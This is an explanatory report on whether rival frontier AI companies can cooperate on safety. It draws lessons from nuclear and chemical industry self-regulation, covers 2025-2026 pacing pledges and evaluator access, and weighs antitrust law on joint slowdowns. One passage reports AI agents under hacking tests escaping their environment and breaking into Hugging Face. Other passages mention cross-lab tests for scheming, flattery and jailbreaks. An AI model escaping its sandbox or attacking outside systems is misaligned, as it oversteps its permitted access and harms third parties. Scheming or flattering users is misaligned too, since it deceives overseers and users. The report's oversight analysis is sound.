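From 2005 the association required its members to get certified by independent auditors, and to complete an audit by the end of 2007. This seemed to answer King and Lenox's main criticism. However, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) explain that the auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and meeting environmental goals, but did not require any particular level of emissions.

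Certification had no measurable effect on emissions or accidents. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members with non-members at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010, before and after certification was introduced, and found no clear effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and found no significant effect. Both studies may have missed small benefits. By 2002, laws and regulations covered about three quarters of Responsible Care's original requirements, up from 13% in 1988, so the programme may have had little left to add.

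### Four conditions for effective self-regulation

The two schemes differed in four ways that probably affected how well they worked:

| Condition | INPO | Responsible Care |
|---|---|---|
| Does one company's accident harm all? | Yes, it could threaten every plant in the country | A disaster does, but ordinary pollution attracts less attention |
| Can outsiders inspect? | Yes, experts from INPO and other utilities examine each plant | Not until 2005, and then mainly the management systems |
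| Can anyone punish a laggard? | Yes, through insurers and the NRC | Only by expulsion, which the association never used |
| Do members compete for the same customers? | Rarely | Often |

These conditions overlap with the payoffs behind the trust threshold. Because the two schemes differ on all four conditions, comparing them can't show which matters most. Certification results suggest that an audit does little if it doesn't measure performance and nobody punishes a poor result. King says in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective schemes combine impartial checks with pressure from government or campaign groups.

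### Do frontier AI developers meet the conditions?

A catastrophe at one AI company would probably harm the others, since governments could respond with strict rules for all of them. After a smaller failure, the company's customers might simply move to a rival, whereas nuclear utilities could not win customers from each other after Three Mile Island. AI companies therefore have a shared interest in preventing the worst accidents, but much less of one in preventing everyday ones. They may also be slow to recognise this interest. Nash notes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public already distrusts, and both INPO and Responsible Care began after a disaster. It helps that there are few AI companies, because this makes free-riding easier to notice.

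An AI company would be harder for outsiders to inspect than a nuclear plant. INPO's inspectors know the equipment and have decades of records of how it fails. Askell and colleagues point out that the decisions of neural networks, the kind of program behind most modern AI, are notoriously difficult to explain. INPO could also borrow inspectors from other utilities without giving away many commercial secrets, while an engineer from a rival AI company might learn how to copy the next model. An AI scheme would therefore need independent inspectors. It would also need public data to show whether it worked. King and Lenox's study was possible only because the law made chemical plants report their emissions, and American AI developers have no similar federal duty.

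Punishment may be the hardest condition to meet. Members had to take INPO seriously because they could hardly run a plant without insurance and could not run one without a licence. An AI scheme would have to control something that developers need just as much, such as insurance, computing power or government contracts. Expelling a developer from a club would not be enough, and competition law may limit how rivals can punish each other.

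Even a strong regulator may weaken if self-regulation seems to be working. Camacho reports that the NRC plans to inspect nuclear plants less often, and that Nieh has justified this by citing the industry's safety culture. *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* (Center on Global Energy Policy, 2026) describes a meeting where participants warned that the NRC's independence was under challenge and suggested that INPO could defend it. If INPO works partly because companies fear the NRC, its success is a poor reason to make the NRC less demanding.

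The nuclear comparison is weakest on competition. Most of the utilities that founded INPO were local monopolies, so a company in Michigan that shut a reactor for repairs did not lose customers to a company in Georgia. The utilities were not racing to build a better reactor either. AI companies sell similar products to the same customers, so a company that delays can lose business to the others. Competition doesn't necessarily destroy a scheme that already works. INPO's members kept sharing safety information after some of them began to compete in the 1990s and 2000s, but they had formed the habit when sharing carried little risk to their business.

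New reactor companies resemble AI developers more closely, because they are trying to get new technology working quickly. In April 2026 nine companies were taking part in a US government programme that aimed to have new reactors running by 4 July. Camacho found that only one of them had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. An adviser to another, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit to rules that INPO had developed for larger reactors. Some of the others may join later, when they have plants to run and need insurance.

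## Can AI companies cooperate on safety while they compete?

Frontier developers have cooperated on safety since 2023, even though they lack most of what made the nuclear industry's scheme work. They began by sharing information and making similar promises, which demanded the least of them. Later they tested each other's models, agreed to let outside evaluators in and began to talk about slowing down together. A company has to reveal or give up more at each stage, so it has more reason to ask whether its rivals are doing the same.

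### Shared information and common promises

In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that promotes safety research and good practice for the most capable models. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In 2025 the members agreed to tell one another about threats, weaknesses in their models and new capabilities that worried them. A company that warns its rivals about a new way to trick a chatbot loses very little and may get a useful warning in return. But the exchanges are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much the companies share.

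Sixteen companies, including Zhipu of China, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to publish a plan that set out what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not do so. The plans were due by the next summit, in February 2025, and about a dozen companies had published one by that spring.

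Anthropic welcomed the commitments but argued that governments needed to enforce the transparency of the plans. The companies had chosen their own danger levels, and each would judge for itself whether it had reached them. Chemical companies in Responsible Care had a similar freedom.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had run their own safety tests on each other's public models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* reports that Anthropic judged OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned with their developers' intentions as its own models. It was more concerned about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially over misuse. Models from both companies tended to flatter users or agree with them too readily.

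OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude 4 models were good at following the right instructions when some conflicted, and at recognising when they were unsure. The models did less well against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. On tests for scheming, in which a model secretly works against the people in charge of it, they did very well or very badly, depending on the test.

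A rival has reason to look hard for faults and to exaggerate them, which makes Anthropic's praise for o3 and o4-mini more believable. However, the exercise did not require either company to hold back a model. The models tested were already on sale, both companies had released newer ones by the time they published the results, and neither had promised to delay a release if the other found a problem. The companies had also relaxed some safeguards outside the models for the tests, so the results don't show how often ordinary users would have encountered these faults.

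### The appeals of 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, committed the company to pause development if it could not make its models safe enough. Anthropic weakened this promise in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026, under which it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is a reasonable policy in a stag hunt, where a player does worst by cooperating alone. But it also means that the promise lapses in a close race, when companies are most tempted to cut corners. In June, Anthropic pledged to slow down if every rival did the same. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* dismisses this as a pledge that Anthropic would never have to keep.

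In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, which hosts models and data. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, OpenAI said the agents had gone looking for solutions to the test. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's decision to run the test.

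On 28 July employees of the leading developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that eventually had more than 1,200 signatories. They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for a deliberate slowdown, because each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask for a pause. A copy of the list from the first day (akrolsmir, 2026, in *Pacing the Frontier*) shows 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous.

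The statement had support from company leaders as well as staff. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it, and that Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. The signatories disagreed with one another, however. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. His colleague Leo Gao wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race", according to Business Standard.

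John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly because the statement would create "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. Axios called the situation a prisoner's dilemma, but common knowledge is much more useful in a stag hunt, where each company would slow down if it expected the others to. The statement is compatible with either game, since in both a company would refuse to slow down alone.

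On 4 September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on AI companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, without waiting for the federal government. The New York State Assembly (2026) published their letter.

Eight days later Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would get permanent access to AI companies, the leading companies would coordinate on safety standards, and democratic and authoritarian governments would coordinate with each other. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman also promised to bring in evaluators. Elon Musk suggested that rivals test one another's models before release, which would have made the 2025 experiment a regular check.

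Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed, arguing that companies already had strong incentives to move at a safe pace without coordinating, according to *AI Round-Up* (2026), a review of the month by the law firm Fladgate. A company does lose money and customers if its product fails badly. But this gives it a reason to prevent only the damage it bears itself, and Hugging Face's experience shows that other people may bear the rest.

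### The White House Accord

On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* lists its four voluntary measures. Each company should:

- use internal controls to monitor its models during training and deployment;
- set up an internal team to oversee those controls;
- have an outside party assess its safety practices independently;
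- appoint an independent committee of its board to receive reports from both.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards. This may turn out to be the most important part of the agreement, because it gives rivals a reason to talk about safety while a lawsuit accuses four of them of conspiring to slow down.

Little in the four measures was new. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* points out that the leading developers already had safety teams, outside evaluations and some board oversight. The 308-word document named no auditors, set no deadlines and included no penalties. None of its measures would make a company delay a model, although four of the signatories had just endorsed a slower pace.

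Government officials and the companies met on 3 December and set some of the dates. Each company would form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards would follow by 31 January 2027, and the companies would aim for their board committees to meet by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A company that missed these dates would be embarrassed, but the White House announced no other consequence.

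### Are the outside evaluators in place?

Evaluators had mostly tested finished models from outside the company. An embedded evaluator has access much like an employee's, and can watch a model being trained, question the staff and see whether the company follows its own rules. In September, Amodei and Altman both promised to allow embedded evaluators, but they still had to settle who the evaluators would be and what they could publish.

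Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic would pay for the work directly and that it and Accenture already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. An evaluator that could lose a much larger contract might soften its findings without anyone asking it to.

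Publication was also in dispute. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings without editorial control. But as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators published, according to two people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies worried that evaluators might carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted to remove confidential information but not to approve whole reports. By 8 October, the talks with Anthropic appeared to have progressed.

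Later in October, Anthropic gave six researchers from METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that tests AI models, the kind of access Amodei had described. In November, OpenAI signed more limited agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table draws on UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
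|---|---|---|
| Access | Work laptops, offices and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, data and staff, depending on the assessment |
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | An agreed topic for each, such as misbehaviour in one large training run |
| Publication | METR publishes its own findings; Anthropic may ask it to remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data | Terms vary; OpenAI may remove confidential information, and Transluce may not publish results about internal models |

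METR can also say publicly whether it thinks Anthropic's removals were justified. Apollo has a similar right at OpenAI, and OpenAI may not remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, considers OpenAI's arrangements worthwhile but well short of what Altman promised. The arrangements are short pilots, and none covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

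People inside OpenAI made the same complaint. In October the company fired three safety researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One of the two, Mikita Balesni, said he had watched auditors bargain for small improvements in access when Altman had already promised them much more. Whoever is right about the dismissals, employees who fear for their jobs are likely to tell evaluators less.

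Outside access has already produced one awkward finding for Anthropic, whose head was asking for a slower pace. METR's researchers reviewed internal data and interviewed staff, then estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. They thought help from AI itself was much of the reason. The public therefore learned about the speedup from an outsider.

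### A joint standards body

Each company still chooses its own evaluators and negotiates its own terms. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been planning a body that could set common terms, which they intended to call the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies hoped to launch the body, without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It still appears to be in planning.

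Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning an AI safety organization that could start work as early as the end of 2026, according to the Chinese business journalist 李 (2026) in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The organization would support third-party testing before a model's release, write rules for reporting accidents, accredit auditors and work out how companies should carry out the promises they had already made. The planners had not decided whether it should test models itself. They did not expect the first round of evaluations to include Meta or many developers of open models, which anyone can download, although a model that became capable enough might be covered later.

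*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies' model is FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers. A government agency supervises FINRA, which can fine brokers or expel them. An expelled firm can hardly stay in business because the law requires most brokers to belong. The AI companies could copy FINRA's rulebook, but without a law requiring membership, their body would be closer to Responsible Care, whose members had little to fear from expulsion.

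### Has anyone slowed down?

A company loses less ground in a race if it pauses as part of an agreement than if it pauses alone. Suppose one developer is twelve weeks ahead of another. If only the leader stops for six weeks, it loses half its lead. If both stop for six weeks, the gap stays at twelve weeks and each gains six weeks for safety work. The leader would still lose ground to any third company that carried on.

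Years before the appeals of 2026, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, worked out how a joint pause might operate:

1. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer pauses some of its work.
3. The other developers hear about the failure and pause related work too.
4. The developers study the danger and put safeguards in place.
5. They resume only when they have met agreed safety conditions.

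Such a scheme could rest on public pressure, an agreement between companies, a shared auditor or the law. The companies have carried out versions of the scheme's first two steps by themselves. The third step would make the pause coordinated, but there is no public sign that they have taken it.

Companies have held back several models on their own. Amodei said Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. OpenAI cancelled the release of its latest model at the end of September because of safety concerns. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, from November to January. He wanted time to improve the model's security against theft and its alignment, and would extend the delay if he was not satisfied by then. Anthropic also stopped using each new frontier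 model in its first 14 days for research on more capable successors.

Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). But its smaller-scale research has continued and will make up some of the lost time. It also released several models in the autumn.

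Outsiders have no easy way to check the delay. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see when training begins. The post accepts that there was probably some delay, because Anthropic's share prospectus disclosed one of more than a month, and a false statement there could have legal consequences. Anthropic's shares rose by almost 16% on the day of Amodei's announcement, which may mean that investors didn't think the delay would be expensive. But some funds had to buy the shares that day because the company was joining a stock index, so the rise is poor evidence either way.

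Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI said it held a model back because of a rival's promise. It is also unclear whether other companies followed their example. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article on the partisan website Freedom Bunker, counts four new Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. If that count is right, Google kept releasing frontier models after endorsing a slower pace, although the releases don't show how fast it was training their successors.

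Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman responded to Amodei's announcement within hours but did not announce a matching delay. According to Ya Libnan's reprint of an Axios article, *AI leaders beg* (2026), they proposed shared limits on how far AI could surpass human intelligence, under which companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold.

### Growing cooperation or cheap promises?

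On a hopeful reading of this record, each form of cooperation has prepared the way for a harder one. In 2025 the companies agreed to exchange information in private. A year later METR's staff had desks at Anthropic and the right to publish what they found there. Anthropic's pledge to bring in evaluators also prompted a similar one from OpenAI, where four organisations are now doing work that they might not otherwise have done.

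Sceptics can point out that the companies have repeatedly signed texts that commit them to very little. Executives from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attended King Charles's launch of the Dumfries House Principles at Buckingham Palace on 4 December. The principles call on developers to share responsibility for foreseeable harms, but they are not designed to shape regulation, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Companies have also sometimes weakened promises that looked likely to become burdensome, as Anthropic did with its policy on pausing and OpenAI seems to have done with employee-like access.

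Kydd's work on reassurance offers a way to judge between these readings, because a signal builds trust only if a company that meant to cheat would be unwilling to send it. Any company could sign the Accord, but one hiding dangerous practices would be much less willing to give METR its internal tools and the right to publish. That arrangement is therefore better evidence of good intentions than all the joint declarations, but so far only one company has accepted it. Anthropic's delay could also be a strong signal if its rivals could verify it.

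On this evidence, companies have made real progress in letting others check their work but almost none in restraining themselves together. The sceptics are right about the pace of development, which each company still decides alone. Amodei himself doesn't expect voluntary promises to be enough, and has written that only a law can ensure that every company complies. Some critics think even his proposals are too modest. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that making the risk very small would probably take many years of slowdown, which American companies could not manage without an agreement with China.

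Better ways to check what companies do could still make joint restraint easier. If OpenAI gave METR the same access that Anthropic has given it, METR could tell each company whether the other had postponed a training run, without revealing what the next model could do. Each could then promise to wait for as long as the other did. They would lose little if the promise failed, because either could resume training as soon as METR reported a breach. However, competition law may forbid two competitors from agreeing to delay their products.

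## Is it legal for rival companies to agree to slow down?

If OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to delay a model for as long as the other did, they would probably break US antitrust (competition) law, and good intentions might not help them. Other kinds of safety cooperation carry much less legal risk, but lawyers have to judge all of them from cases about other industries.

### What the Sherman Act forbids

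Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so the Supreme Court applies the ban only to unreasonable restraints. A company that slows down alone does not violate section 1, because the offence requires an agreement.

Some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or rig bids, are illegal per se, which means that once a plaintiff proves the agreement, the court will not consider the rivals' reasons for it. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against any benefits to it. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that agreements to limit output are usually illegal per se. A coordinated pause looks like such an agreement, since rivals would be agreeing to stop developing and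 releasing products.

A court might still choose the rule of reason. The Supreme Court did so in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about limits on televised college football, because a sports league cannot exist without some agreement among its teams. The Court nonetheless ruled the limits illegal. AI developers would find it harder to argue that their product requires an agreement, since they already sell chatbots without agreeing to pause.

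### The engineers who thought competition was dangerous

In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from discussing prices with clients who had not yet chosen an engineer. When the US government sued, the society argued that competing on price would lead engineers to do cheap work that endangered the public.

The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978 without deciding whether the society was right about engineering. It reasoned that Congress had already decided, in passing the Sherman Act, that competition leads to better goods and services as well as lower prices. Under the rule of reason, a defendant may argue that an agreement helps competition, but not that competition itself is harmful. The Court called the society's argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It said that an exception for dangerous goods and services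 would amount to repealing the Act, and that anyone who wanted one should ask Congress.

This is a problem for a joint pause even if the per se rule doesn't apply, because a court might not count the pause's main benefit, a lower risk of disaster, in its favour. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI, since the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who aren't customers. But a collapsing bridge can also kill people who never hired the engineer, so the difference may be mainly one of scale.

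A company's lawyers also have to consider the cost of being wrong. Private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials approve of the agreement.

### Four agreements, from least to most risky

A safety agreement becomes riskier as it leaves each company less to decide for itself:

1. Sharing information about dangerous flaws is the safest, because each company still decides what to build and when to sell it. Several experts cited in The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* pointed out that US antitrust authorities have already said companies may share information about cybersecurity. The risk rises if the companies also discuss prices or release dates.
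2. Common tests are fairly safe, since they help customers compare products, and courts usually apply the rule of reason to industry standards. The danger is that some companies will rig the test. In the 1980s makers of steel tubing for electrical wires packed a meeting of a fire-safety association to keep plastic tubing out of its code, and the Supreme Court refused to give them immunity. An AI test that only the largest developers could afford might lead to a similar lawsuit.
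3. Common release thresholds are considerably riskier. Under the "checkpoints" that the law firm Holland & Knight describes, a model with a certain dangerous capability would have to meet agreed safety conditions before its developer went any further. A court could see this as a quality standard or as a limit on output. The companies would be safer if an independent body recommended the threshold and each decided for itself whether to follow it.
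4. A joint slowdown is the riskiest, because limiting output is the whole purpose of the agreement.

The wording of an agreement also matters. Holland & Knight note that a court would view a promise to slow down together very differently from a promise to jointly fund safety research while each company sets its own timetable. But a court will also look at what the companies do.

Firm commitments, duties to notify one another, verification and penalties for cheating would help rivals trust a pause, but they also make it riskier in court because, as Felstead points out, they all help to prove that an agreement exists. A vague understanding would be harder to prove, but rivals could break it more easily.

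Using METR or another evaluator as a go-between might reduce the risk. Felstead considers it more defensible for each company to sign a separate contract with a shared auditor, but one company's failed test would still hold back another's product. Recent cases about hotel prices suggest that courts may disagree about such arrangements. According to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), a federal appeals court in July 2026 revived a claim that Atlantic City casino hotels had colluded by giving private data to the same pricing software and largely following its recommendations. A year earlier, the appeals court that covers California had upheld the dismissal of a similar case about Las Vegas, although the arguments differed somewhat.

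### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, also called xAI) in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs say the coordination began with the employees' statement in July. They date most of it to 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, publicly endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace. They also say a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable.

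According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, the complaint argues that the law does not allow "competitors to decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". This is essentially the rule from the engineers' case.

The plaintiffs do not object if a company slows down by itself. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that they also do not object if the companies ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. The Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying since 1961, even for laws that would reduce competition. That could make the July statement weak evidence, because its signatories mainly asked the US government to act.

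The plaintiffs will first have to prove there was an agreement. Executives who praise the same essay in public have not necessarily promised each other anything. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's top lobbyist, said his company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, but companies can discuss safety without agreeing to slow down.

The AI subscribers will also have to show that the agreement harmed them. The Legal 500 describes a separate case in which consumers claimed that Google's deals to be the default search engine had held back innovation. The judge dismissed their claims because the consumers had no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have existed. The subscribers may similarly need evidence that they would have had better models sooner. The companies can point out that they have never publicly agreed on a joint pause and have kept releasing models.

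So far, the reported disputes have been about procedure and have not settled whether the companies made an illegal agreement. In October, the plaintiffs opposed SpaceXAI's attempt to separate itself from the case and invoke arbitration (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). On 16 November, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* that the judge had refused to let the company separate.

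The same four companies and Meta also face a lawsuit for not slowing down. On 12 November four non-profit organisations asked a California state court to stop all five from developing or releasing new models, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. If the court ordered this, the companies could obey without violating the Sherman Act, because they would not be acting on an agreement among themselves.

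### Do the companies need a waiver?

Amodei wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", though it would not have to take part in them. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work, and Lehane saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety. Both companies may be right, because they can probably discuss flaws and tests under existing law but would need protection for a joint slowdown. Amodei also suggested limits on computing power and training runs, according to Holland & Knight. A waiver that covered only conversations might not protect an agreement on such limits.

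Officials have been hostile to the idea. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), gave his personal opinion that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for an antitrust exemption while seeking rules that could keep new competitors out. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October the companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption, which the administration dismissed as "moat-digging". Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

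Congress is divided over an antitrust exemption for AI. Some senators had tried to add one to a defence bill, Gold (2026) reported in September in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. Senator Josh Hawley said "No to the antitrust exemption", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. He wants to make companies pay for harm caused by AI agents they designed recklessly.

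The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers some protection by requiring courts to apply the rule of reason to joint research ventures. If the partners notify the government in time, a successful plaintiff can usually recover only its actual losses instead of three times as much. These protections would suit a shared project to develop safety tests. But the Act generally does not protect an agreement that restricts the partners' other research, as a slowdown would. Holland & Knight therefore describe its protection as only partial.

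Companies can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. A favourable answer would make a common test or threshold much less risky, but the department can change its mind, and its answer does not bind subscribers or state governments. The department and the FTC have opened a joint inquiry into guidance on collaboration between competitors. Felstead suggests that new guidance could explain when a pause would be judged under the rule of reason, though the guidance would not bind the courts either.

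The Defense Production Act comes closer to a waiver. It gives companies a defence against antitrust lawsuits when they carry out a voluntary agreement the government has approved for national defence. The government used it in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. But officials have to supervise the meetings, and Congress designed the Act largely to increase supply, so it would be an awkward basis for a slowdown.

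Only Congress can remove the problem completely. It could pass an exemption allowing companies to agree on a pause, or require them to stop when a model exceeds a specified danger level. Felstead considers a requirement the cleanest solution, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy, but he thinks it is the least likely in the near term.

### Does the White House Accord give legal cover?

The signatories of the White House Accord promised to meet regularly to establish standards. This promise does not protect them from an antitrust lawsuit, because the Accord is a voluntary document and the president cannot suspend a law by signing one.

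The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940). Oil companies had bought up surplus petrol to keep prices high, and argued that federal officials knew about it. The Court said that even if officials had "winked at" the programme, the companies would have gained no immunity, because they had not used the specific procedure Congress had set for obtaining it.

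The Accord may still help protect companies in practice. The Justice Department would look foolish if it sued companies for holding meetings the president had encouraged, and discussing standards is not illegal in itself. But subscribers and states could still sue over anything the companies agreed to at those meetings. A careful company would bring a lawyer, keep to a written agenda and avoid discussing when it planned to release its next model.

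### Agreements for the public benefit in Europe

American permission would not settle the matter abroad. The EU's main rule on agreements between companies, Article 101 of its treaty, specifically mentions agreements that limit technical development. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. (Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the cartel.)

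However, EU law allows a restrictive agreement if it brings economic or technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefits, restricts no more than necessary and leaves enough competition. In 1999 the European Commission let manufacturers agree to stop making and importing the least efficient washing machines. It counted the benefits to society of lower pollution as well as customers' savings on electricity. AI developers could use this decision to defend a common safety threshold, though a reduction in the risk of disaster would be harder to measure than a reduction in electricity use.

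The UK has a similar exemption. In its 2023 guidance, the competition authority treats climate agreements generously and counts their benefits to all British consumers, but it does not extend this approach to other public benefits. Ministers can also exempt an agreement for "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy". Developers therefore have more room to defend an agreement on safety grounds in Europe and Britain than in an American court, but they could still lose.

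### Does competition protect AI users?

An agreement can be illegal and still leave users better off. Competition protects people best when they can judge a product and switch to another. It gives AI subscribers better models for their money and encourages companies to fix faults that users notice, but it does much less for outsiders such as Hugging Face.

Nick Rowley, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer in the subscribers' lawsuit, says that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies control its safety. He and Amodei agree that AI poses a grave danger, but Rowley does not trust the companies to manage it together.

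His view has some historical support. In 1969 the US government accused the largest American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls while claiming to cooperate on developing them. The carmakers settled the case. AI companies might likewise use a safety agreement to avoid competing on safety.

Rival companies could profit from a pause even if it made nobody safer. Suppose four companies each save $1 billion by postponing a training run for three months, and because all of them wait, none loses customers. They would have a reason to agree even if the danger were imaginary. Their subscribers would pay the same price for older models. Before allowing such a pause, a government would need to know what safety work the companies would do during it, and would need the power to end it if they didn't do that work.

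Hawley's liability plan would keep the companies competing but make them pay for some of the harm they do to outsiders. It might work well for hacked websites and crashed hospital systems. It is less suited to a catastrophe, because the damage could exceed what a company can pay, and a court can order payment only after the damage has happened.

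## Can rival governments cooperate on AI risk?

A US law could make every American developer stop when a model became too dangerous, but it could not stop a Chinese developer. Stopping both would take an agreement between two governments that distrust each other. The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other at least as much, but they still agreed on several ways to avoid a war that neither wanted.

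### How Cold War enemies cooperated on safety

In July 1957, 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in the Canadian village of Pugwash to discuss nuclear weapons. They came as individuals and spoke off the record, so they could explore ideas without committing their governments. They also understood the same physics, and some of them had access to their leaders. At later Pugwash meetings, American scientists argued that missile defences were dangerous because an enemy would respond by building more missiles. Soviet leaders were sceptical at first, but in 1972 they signed a treaty that limited such defences. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista gives the scientists part of the credit, though the cost of the defences probably mattered too.

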